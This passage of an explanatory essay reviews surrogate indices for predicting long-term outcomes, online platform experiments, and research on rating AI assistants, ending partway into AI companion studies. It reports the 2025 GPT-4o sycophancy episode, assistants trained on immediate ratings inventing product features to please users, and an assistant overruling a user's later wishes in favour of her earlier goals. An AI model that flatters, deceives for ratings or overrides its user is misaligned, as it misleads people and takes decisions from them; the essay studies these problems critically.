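Levitt's results give Maya some reason to suspect that she is overrating the risks of leaving, but only a little, because the estimates for moving and for going back to school are consistent with both large gains and losses. The seating studies suggest that she would probably make friends with whoever works at the next bench, but they don't show whether those friends would make up for the ones she left. If she tossed a coin herself and started looking for reasons to toss again, she would learn which way she leans at twenty-six. To learn how people like her feel at thirty-two,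 she would need results from a random draw held at least six years ago, or a researcher who could predict people's later answers from their earlier ones.

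## Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term measures

A cancer trial may take ten years to show whether a treatment helps patients live longer, so medical researchers often measure whether it shrinks tumours instead. Tumour size is a proxy, an early measure used in place of a much later outcome. A researcher could treat Maya's first year at the workshop in the same way. If people's answers after one year predicted how they judged their lives after six, a new experiment on apprenticeships would take one year instead of six.

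### Combining several proxies

One proxy rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, worked out how to combine several. Their surrogate index is the long-term outcome that a researcher would expect for a person, given her short-term proxies and background facts such as her age:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the proxies and X is the background facts. P shows which of two groups a person belongs to. In the experimental group, E, researchers know who received the treatment and have measured everyone's proxies, but the long-term outcome is still years away. In the observational group, O, they have measured both the proxies and the long-term outcome, but don't know who was treated.

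Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, describe the method in three steps. Researchers first use the observational group to find a formula that predicts the outcome from the proxies. Next, they apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. Finally, they compare the average prediction for treated people with the average for untreated people.

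Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with a 1-point rise in the percentage of pupils who finish school, and each extra point in reading with a rise of half a point. The predicted effect on the percentage who finish is:

4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5

### Three assumptions

The prediction is right only if three conditions hold. W is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for everyone else, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

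Within the experiment, there must be no hidden common causes of who gets the treatment and how people do:

W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1) | X, P = E

Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome they would have without it. S(1) and S(0) are the values the proxies would take with and without the treatment. Assigning the treatment at random makes this assumption true by design.

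The whole effect of the treatment must also pass through the proxies, an assumption known as surrogacy:

W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E

Surrogacy requires that, once researchers know a pupil's test scores and background, learning whether she was in a small class doesn't change their prediction of whether she will finish school. The prediction would change if small classes also improved social skills that the tests miss and that help pupils finish school. Even if small classes help only by raising test scores, surrogacy can fail when something unrecorded, such as a pupil's health, affects both her scores and her chance of finishing school.

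Finally, the relation between proxies and outcome must be the same in both groups, which Athey and colleagues call comparability:

P ⊥ Y | S, X

A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a case where short-term results may not reliably predict long-term ones. Researchers might measure how job training affects early employment in Guatemala, then use Mexican social security records to predict later employment. The prediction could be wrong because a good first year of work may lead to a steady career in one country but not the other.

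Researchers who have only the two incomplete groups can't test these assumptions, because any data they collect will be consistent with all three. Newer methods are designed to rely on weaker assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) deals with hidden common causes, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) uses a large stock of past experiments, which hardly anyone outside big companies has.

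### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tried the index on an experiment that had already finished. In the late 1980s, a Californian programme called GAIN helped randomly chosen welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were offered the programme and 1,040 were not, and researchers tracked their employment for 36 quarters (nine years). Over that time, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

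Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict that figure from the early ones. Their observational group was 13,725 people from three other parts of California. The table compares the index with the simplest alternative, assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Prediction from the index |
|---|---|---|
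| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index was almost exactly right, while the simple method gave nearly double the true effect. The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could get, which produced large early gains that later shrank. The index allowed for this because, in the other counties, having a job early on only partly predicted having one years later. The index was also more precise, with a standard error of 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year experiment, although the paper's summary puts the reduction at 35%.

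However, the index was badly wrong after one quarter and still much too low after three. Recognising that six quarters were enough required already knowing the long-term result. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that a researcher studying a new job-training programme could look up how long to wait.

Because they had the full data, they could also check the assumptions. Once they had six quarters of proxies, knowing whether someone had been offered the programme barely improved the prediction, as surrogacy requires. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere with the same early records. A gap like this doesn't bias the estimated effect if it is the same for everyone, because it cancels out when researchers compare treated and untreated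 people.

Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise, so most of the apparent precision came from the assumption. The test was also easier than Maya's would be, because the outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six that Athey and colleagues used to predict it. Those six quarters contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points.

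Bernard and colleagues tested the index more broadly on nine randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years later. The index underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, partly because the researchers lacked some of the proxies they needed. That error is larger than the lasting gain in life satisfaction that Swedish lottery players got from winning $100,000. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is sensible for similar programmes, but an index that underestimates effects on average can still overestimate the effect of a particular programme.

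### A better proxy and a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a proxy that really does improve the outcome, and still make the outcome worse. Suppose a workshop gives its apprentices a carving machine, so that they make handsome scrolls from the first week. Their enjoyment of the first year rises by 2 points, and each point of enjoyment adds 0.5 to their satisfaction six years later, because people who enjoy the start work harder at what follows. But they never learn to carve properly by hand, which lowers their later satisfaction by 1.5:

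Effect predicted from enjoyment: 2 × 0.5 = +1

Direct effect of the machine: −1.5

Total effect: 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. It won approval because patients with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart disease, but later trials found that it significantly increased such deaths. The pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot are a milder example, since they did better in practice but worse in the exam.

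*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy, as the carving machine does? Could the proxy and the outcome be correlated only because something else causes both? Could the treatment change the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on the proxy?

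The last possibility is the easiest to overlook. Imagine that a workshop starts a weekly social evening. Half the apprentices already have plenty of company, and they have 3 more conversations a week, which make no difference to their satisfaction. The other half are shy and start avoiding the workshop after hours, so they have 1 conversation fewer, and each conversation is worth a point to them. The average apprentice has 1 more conversation a week, and a conversation is worth half a point on average, so a researcher would predict a gain of half a point. In fact satisfaction falls by half a point:

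(3 × 0 + (−1) × 1) ÷ 2 = −0.5

### What online platforms have found

Online companies have more experience with such predictions than anyone else. The largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year, in which randomly chosen users see a changed version of a product. Most of these experiments last two weeks or less, but the companies care about whether people will still be using the product months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who met for a one-day workshop. They focus mainly on ranking algorithms, but note that developers who adjust a chatbot may face a similar problem.

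Most of them thought that early and late effects usually point the same way. The best evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 changed versions of the service. It predicted each version's 63-day effect from 14 days of data, and reached the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

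That figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the versions had no statistically significant effect at two months. Someone who always answered "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The index picked out 65% of the versions that were clear improvements at two months. Of the versions it picked out, 79% were clear improvements and none was clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company can make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more of the shorter tests. That works well for Netflix, but Maya has only one life and can't make up for missed improvements this way.

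Two months is also a short time. Some of the reversals that Sigerson and colleagues list took much longer to appear:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook applied fewer quality filters | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
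| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Bing made its search results less relevant | More effort spent refining searches | People came back less often |

The Facebook filters mainly kept out clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. People who saw more of this content were more active for a while, then used the site less. Short pricing experiments at Airbnb can also show an effect in the wrong direction, because guests book different numbers of days ahead. Video games that push players hard to spend money earn more at first and then lose the players.

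The experts suspect that such reversals get more attention than they deserve because they make good stories. They may be right, but they acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce. Companies stop most experiments early, especially those that are going badly, so nobody sees how the abandoned changes would have turned out.

Even when an effect keeps the same direction over time, its size can change a great deal. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, varied how many adverts almost 35 million listeners heard on Pandora, an internet radio service, and kept each person at the same level for 21 months. The adverts put people off three times as much as a month-long experiment would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes another Pandora experiment, in which the effect on listening took more than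 a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled within six months. How long researchers need to wait therefore depends on the outcome they are measuring, even for the same change to the same service.

Goli and colleagues also checked whether they could have learned the effect of adverts without an experiment, by comparing listeners who happened to hear more or fewer of them. They tried several standard statistical methods, including some that follow the same people over time, but the estimates were often biased and some had the wrong sign. A surrogate index may have the same problem, because its formula usually comes from the same kind of data. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service heavily this week and next year, so heavy use this week predicts use next year even if getting someone to use it more this week would have no lasting effect.

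Sigerson and colleagues prefer to learn the formula from past experiments, by checking which early effects went with which late ones. This takes at least as many long experiments as there are proxies, and usually far more, because chance differences between groups can push an early and a late measure in the same direction and look like a real connection. Many companies don't have enough long experiments, so the experts often use an early value of the outcome itself instead, such as this week's usage to predict usage in six months, and it is often hard to find a better proxy.

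A proxy can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to improve the proxy itself. If users who return after a week tend to stay for months, a team might send everyone a reminder every seven days. More people would return after a week, but for a reason unrelated to why earlier users stayed. The experts conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments are very useful for checking a proxy.

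### Coming back and being glad of it

In nearly all these experiments, the long-term outcome is whether people keep using something. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on an earlier industry workshop, defines retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform". *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) is a recent example of how companies pursue retention. It looks for early behaviour that predicts whether people will keep returning, and finds that saving items and exploring a subject in depth are better predictors than fast browsing.

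Whether people keep returning is a better target than clicks, but people can keep returning to something they wish they could give up. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that they may return from habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want overall. They may spend hours on a platform and get very little from it, and if a company keeps pushing for more use, their use may climb steadily until they suddenly quit. In that model, more use makes people happier for some kinds of content and less happy for others, so a company that sees only their use can't tell which is happening.

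Someone may ring one old friend every Sunday out of guilt and another twice a year with great pleasure. An index trained to predict whether two people will still be in touch would score the first friendship higher. A similar index for a craft, trained to predict whether people will still be practising, would count everyone who gave up as a failure, including those who learned what they wanted and left content.

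Reflective endorsement is much harder to predict because researchers have to ask people for it. A company can automatically record whether users came back, but not whether they are glad they did, and people who regret a decision may be less willing to answer a survey. Changes to ranking algorithms also have little effect on broad measures such as well-being, usually less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

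The simplest proxy is also less reliable for endorsement than for use. This week's listening is a small sample of the same behaviour as next year's, but after a year of sharpening tools, Maya is judging a different life from the one she will have after six years, perhaps by different standards. *Compass* (2026), which deals with social media feeds, argues that people form their reflective preferences by thinking repeatedly about how they want to spend their time, and revise them as their goals change, so they can't simply state them on demand. If so, this probably applies even more to preferences about careers.

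Correctly predicting whether Maya would later endorse each path may still not be enough to rank the two, because people may come to approve of whichever path they took, as nearly everyone in Levitt's coin-toss study did.

### An index for Maya's apprenticeship

Suppose a group of workshops admits qualified applicants by lottery, and a researcher follows both the winners and the losers. The long-term outcome is each person's answer six years later, on a scale from 0 to 10, to the question: "How glad are you of the course your life has taken since you applied?" The researcher doesn't want to wait that long, so she asks about three proxies after a year.

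To find out how much weight to give each proxy, she needs an observational group of people who applied years ago, answered the same questions after a year and have since given their six-year answers. The group should include people who stayed at home and people who dropped out. The background facts would include age, earlier experience of the craft and how many close friends each person stood to leave behind.

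Nobody seems to have collected such data, so the numbers here are invented:

| Proxy after one year, from 0 to 10 | Weight in the index | Winners' average minus losers' | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get better at her work | 0.4 | +3 | +1.2 |
| Has people nearby she can rely on | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Feels close to her old friends | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to +0.5, so the index predicts that winning a place will leave people half a point gladder after six years. The proxies leave out hours at the bench and calls home because people can keep up both without being glad of them. One proxy is whether people want to get better at the work, which can be true even of those who, like Callard's aspirants, have only begun to care about it.

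The lottery rules out hidden causes that affect both who goes and how they fare. Comparability is doubtful, because earlier applicants faced a different market for violins. But **surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail**. Suppose two women, one at the workshop and one at home, give identical answers after a year. Surrogacy requires the researcher to expect the same six-year answer from both, yet the woman at the workshop still has another year of sharpening and four years of carving ahead of her. Sigerson and colleagues raise the same problem about permanent changes to a product, which keep affecting people after the experiment has measured its proxies. The apprenticeship may also change what the first woman cares about, and so the standard she will use to judge her life.

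The researcher can at least show how much the prediction could change if the proxies miss some effects. If five more years at the workshop could add or subtract up to 1 point in ways that the proxies miss, the prediction of +0.5 becomes a range from −0.5 to +1.5. The researcher then couldn't tell whether winning a place was good or bad for people on average.

The researcher could narrow the range by measuring the proxies after three years instead of one. By then the apprentices would have carved for a year and would know something about the work that the first-year answers leave out, but she would save only three years of waiting instead of five. She should also follow the first applicants for the full six years and check whether winning a place still predicts how glad they are after accounting for the proxies. If it does, the index has missed part of the effect of winning. Maya would be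 thirty-two by then, but the researcher could correct the index for later applicants.

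## Ratings of AI assistants given at once and given later

Researchers studying apprenticeships would have to wait at least a year for their proxies, but developers of AI assistants often train on ratings that people give within seconds of reading an answer. If Maya asks a chatbot whether to take the apprenticeship and presses the thumbs-up button, she has rated its advice before acting on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then makes similar answers more likely, even if the answer she liked misleads her for six years.

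### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering after an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. The chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

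During training, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Shifting the weights can be enough to change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer to Maya scores 7 on the main signal and 3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 5 and 8. Let *w* be the weight on the thumbs signal:

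Honest: 7(1 − *w*) + 3*w*

Flattering: 5(1 − *w*) + 8*w*

When *w* is 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 6.2 to 5.6. Raising *w* to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 6.2 to 5.4, even though Maya likes each answer as much as before.

The results of OpenAI's usual automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

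We can learn less about long-term preferences from this episode than that promise suggests. OpenAI had changed several things at once and didn't separately estimate the effect of the thumbs signal. It also spotted the problem within days, without waiting to learn how anyone's decisions turned out.

### Regret within the same conversation

To find out whether people come to regret advice they liked, researchers need to know what those people did with it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They focused on conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether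 harm followed.

A language model graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Maya's question about leaving her friends would fall into the riskier group.

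About 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270, showed signs that someone had already acted against their own values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then returned to the conversation to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, but those in which people seemed to have acted against their values got a much lower share. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, and most of them apparently never realised that the belief was false. Anthropic's summary, that people tend to like such exchanges in the moment but rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on them, is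 therefore true of actions people regretted but not of false beliefs they adopted.

The researchers did not go back to anyone later, so this is not a true comparison of early and late ratings. They found regret only when a person expressed it in the same conversation. They also used expressions of regret to identify people who had acted against their values, so low ratings from this group are to be expected. The group would not include someone who sent Claude's draft and was glad she did, or someone who regretted it a month later but didn't say so in the conversation. The study therefore can't show what share of people who liked the advice came to regret it.

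Developers don't have to train a model directly on users' ratings. With a language model's help, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts meant to lead Claude to take over someone's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each and used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Selecting answers this way did not change the share of disempowering ones much, though the raw ratings might suggest that it would rise.

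### Rating the outcome instead of the forecast

Developers could wait for the consequences of advice before asking for a rating, but that is slow, and it would be wrong to let people suffer from bad advice just to collect data. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this:

1. A user asks the assistant for advice, such as which of three televisions to buy.
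2. The user chooses one, or buys nothing.
3. A second language model, the world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have the resolution the user needed.
4. An evaluator who has seen the outcomes compares two such episodes and picks the better service.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of advice that won.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will go. Liang and colleagues express the difference as two expected values, where U is how much the outcome is worth to the user:

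Rating at once: E[U | what the user believes after the advice]

Rating in hindsight: E[U | what the world model believes about the world]

The assistant can raise the first value by making the user too hopeful, but this can't raise the second as long as nothing the assistant says affects how the world model represents the televisions.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the user, an unsuitable one is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. None of the three is suitable, but the assistant claims that one is, and the user is 90% sure that this is true:

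Lying, rated at once: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Lying, rated in hindsight: −1

If the assistant tells the truth, the user buys nothing and both values are 0. Lying therefore scores higher than telling the truth when users rate immediately, but lower when they rate in hindsight.

With partial hindsight, the evaluator gets limited information about the outcome, such as whether the television she bought meets her requirement. With oracle hindsight, she gets all the information, which might include that another suitable television was cheaper.

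In the simulations, a language model also played the user and the evaluator. Liang and colleagues scored satisfaction and the true value of the purchase on the same scale, from −1 to 1. When they trained a small assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 but the true value was −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true value 0.18. With oracle hindsight, the two matched closely. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered the true value for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

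The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person had to find a product that met a given requirement, and rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met it.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
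| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can be similar even when the quality of advice differs greatly. But the second rating came shortly after the first, nobody had to use the television, and the researchers had chosen the requirement. The experiment shows how ratings change when people learn a fact they lacked but still want the same things.

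### Simulating six years

For Maya, the world model would have to simulate an apprenticeship instead of a purchase. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a comparison of two policies can go wrong when the simulation stops early. If γ is the discount factor and each period's reward lies between a minimum and a maximum, then after *n* simulated periods the error is at most:

γⁿ × (maximum − minimum) ÷ (1 − γ)

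Let each year of Maya's life score between 0 and 10, and let γ be 0.95. With no simulation, the comparison could be off by as much as 200 points. Simulating six years reduces this only to 147, because most of her life comes after the apprenticeship. Simulating forty reduces it to 26. These are worst cases, but they assume that the simulation is right about the years it covers.

That assumption is reasonable for a television, whose resolution is listed in a table of product details. For the apprenticeship, the world model would need figures on how often people like Maya quit, make new friends or end up with their own workshop. Without them, its predictions would be guesses.

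Liang and colleagues point out that a world model's mistakes give the assistant no incentive to deceive users, because the mistakes don't depend on what it tells them. They also found that the true value was still positive, at 0.12, with a much smaller world model. But a mistake can do harm without encouraging deception. If every simulated apprentice ends up with a thriving business, the assistant will learn to recommend apprenticeships to everybody, which will often be bad advice.

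An evaluator would probably read even a perfect simulation as a page of text. Like the readers who chose between whole lives, she would be judging a story about six years, with two years of sharpening tools reduced to a sentence. If Maya were the evaluator, she would learn what happens to her at thirty-two but would still judge it by what she wants at twenty-six. The world model could also predict the rating she would give at thirty-two, but by then she might approve of either path. Liang and colleagues accept that long, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

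### Asking again after something has happened

Instead of simulating Maya's later rating, researchers can ask her for it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks people about the same conversation twice. When a user talks to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or job applications, BITE asks her to rate the answers. It then looks for a related email in her Gmail account, such as a booking confirmation. When it finds one, it shows her the conversation again and asks whether she would change her ratings.

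Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them got a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The table shows which ratings changed. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if ratings had no real tendency to change.

| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
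| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Interviews suggested some reasons why ratings changed. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, but one replied that the policy no longer applied. Another discussed a school project with a chatbot, then consulted several papers and raised its ratings for relevance and accuracy.

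Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only just. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 by luck is 23%:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

The 71 pairs of ratings also came from only eight people, and one disappointed student could account for many of them. If we counted each person once, and seven of the eight had lowered their trust, the result would not be significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.07). Ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale can fall further than they can rise, which could explain part of the pattern.

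Even if the fall is real, its cause is unclear. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no comparison group that gave a second rating without a related email, so the email, the passing of time and the reminder could each have lowered trust. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of chatbots' praise. Also, 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, and very few were about jobs or relationships. BITE shows that researchers can collect second ratings in daily life, but we can't learn from it how often people change their minds about advice like Maya's.

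Following people for longer would intrude more on their privacy. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, which is one reason they couldn't see what happened next. BITE has to read people's chats and emails to match a conversation with an email. It keeps their browsing history on their own computers and asks permission each time before sharing the part between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as choosing individual web addresses.

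At the rate in this study, Maya would get about 1,400 requests for a second rating over six years. Her emails would also include messages from friends who had never agreed to take part. With Maya's permission, a researcher could instead save one conversation and send it back to her once a year with a few questions. That would miss the moment when she learned something important, but it wouldn't require anyone to monitor her life.

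### Effects that no single rating contains

Some effects of an assistant build up over many conversations, so asking later about any one conversation would miss them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean training AI on what people prefer in the moment while paying too little attention to what follows. Suppose Maya moves away and asks an assistant to draft her messages to an old friend. She may sincerely give all 150 drafts a thumbs-up and find after three years that she no longer knows what to write without help, even though no single draft was a mistake.

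Denton and colleagues review evidence of such effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of who they are. For example, a year-long study of cancer specialists found that AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Trials of AI companions have also looked for gradual changes in people's social lives. The review also covers benefits, including relief from loneliness and practice for difficult conversations. It doesn't treat training methods as the only cause of harm.

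Their strongest evidence that better targets are hard to find comes from online platforms, which replaced clicks with retention as a target, even though retention can still reward compulsive use. Developers of AI assistants could make the same mistake if they took "long-term" to mean that people were still subscribed a year later.

Long-term measures are slow and expensive. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that diaries and panels are hard to run on a large scale, and that too many other things affect people's lives to trace a change to one behavior of a model. The results also tend to arrive after developers have finished training the model. Their case that immediate ratings leave out important effects is convincing, but it doesn't show that any available long-term measure would produce a better assistant.

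In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that developers should build systems that help people flourish as well as avoid harm. They say training on preferences can work against this, because people may prefer flattery over truth and quick answers over understanding. They propose training on records of long relationships between users and assistants, and giving assistants a memory that prioritizes a user's long-term projects over her impulsive requests.

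Since long-term records are scarce, Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest measuring early signs of flourishing, such as whether people feel more capable, more in control and closer to others. Another sign is whether the assistant helps someone finish a task while teaching her to do it alone. This sign is a safer measure for a craft, because feeling capable can mislead people, as it did the pupils who practised mathematics with the tutoring chatbot. An assistant trained to make apprentices feel skilled could even leave them less skilled, which would be a case of the surrogate paradox.

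### When an assistant thinks it knows better

An assistant that pursues Maya's long-term good may start to overrule her. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise this danger and distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that somebody else imposes on her. They compare agreed guidance to hiring a doctor or lawyer, whose judgement clients rely on while keeping the final decision. On this view, an assistant may resist what Maya wants today if that conflicts with a long-term goal she has stated herself.

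This works well when Maya still has the same goal. If she asks the assistant to stop her from browsing the internet during practice, she will probably want it to hold firm when she gets bored. But suppose she tells it at twenty-six that she is determined to finish the apprenticeship, then asks two years later for help with a resignation letter. She may be having a bad week, or she may have learned that the work doesn't suit her, as many students at Berea College learned about science. The assistant can't tell which from her earlier consent. If it treats her request as an impulse, it will be overruling her with a goal she set when she knew less about the work.

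The comparison with doctors also has limits, because an AI system can reach far more people than a doctor can. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors have considerable power over what patients believe and can do, which is why they are trained in ethics and expected to respect patients' autonomy. A doctor's bias affects the patients she sees, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew its update. If one system nudged them all towards the same idea of a good life, even a small bias could affect many careers and friendships.

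Using later ratings as the target creates another problem, because an assistant could earn a high rating from Maya at thirty-two either by helping her build a life she loves or by gradually persuading her to expect less from her friends. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and by which values. This would make those choices easier to criticise, though someone would still have to make them.

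The objection is weaker when later feedback only makes an assistant more truthful. In the shopping experiment, hindsight led the assistant to stop inventing features, and users could still decide for themselves what they needed in a television. An assistant could similarly learn from former apprentices' reports to warn Maya about the two years of sharpening without deciding for her whether they are worth it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could also check in with people from time to time. When Maya asks for her resignation letter, the assistant could offer to show her what she wrote at twenty-six about why she wanted to go, then write the letter if she still wants it.

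## Studies of AI companions and how they change what people want

If Maya talks to an assistant every evening for a year, the conversations may change what she wants, and therefore the standard she uses to rate the assistant. Studies of AI companions, the chatbots people use for company, emotional support or romance, have found some of these changes. Talking to a companion is a little like making a friend, since people tell it about themselves and may grow attached to it over months. But an experimenter can assign someone a companion, which isn't possible with a friend.

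### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 people (85%) finished.

The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or in social health, which was scored from 18 questions on topics such as friendships and family. But a trial with about 78 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.45 standard deviations. That is 12 times the effect of a $100,000 lottery prize on life satisfaction, so this trial could easily have missed a smaller effect that mattered.

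People in the chatbot group wanted company more than the players did on days 7 and 14, scoring about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was no longer detectable. Guingrich and Graziano describe what they measured as a desire to connect with other people, but they asked only whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to, so some may have had the chatbot in mind.

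The trial also measured a revealed preference, because people were free to stop once the payments ended. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the respondents in the Replika group, 22% had kept using the chatbot after the trial, compared with 62% in the games group who had kept playing. So using the chatbot for ten minutes a day did not become a lasting habit for most people. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently.

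People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But their social health scores were not detectably different from other people's. People's reports of how the chatbot affected them seem to have depended partly on how they saw it.

### Four weeks with an unfamiliar chatbot

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 to talk once a week for four weeks to Study Bot, a plain chatbot built for the research. About 76% stayed in the study. Participants rated Study Bot after each conversation, and the researchers compared these ratings with how the same people had described their own companions.

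At first people rated their own companion and Study Bot differently, but the ratings began to converge from the third week. People's views of their own companion also strongly predicted their views of Study Bot. People would be unlikely to rate a new acquaintance like an old friend after three conversations, so these ratings may partly reflect habits they bring from one chatbot to the next.

The study measured attachment and how people perceived and engaged with the chatbots. It had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether Study Bot made anyone's life better. Participants also didn't have to choose between Study Bot and another way to spend the time.

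### A month with ChatGPT

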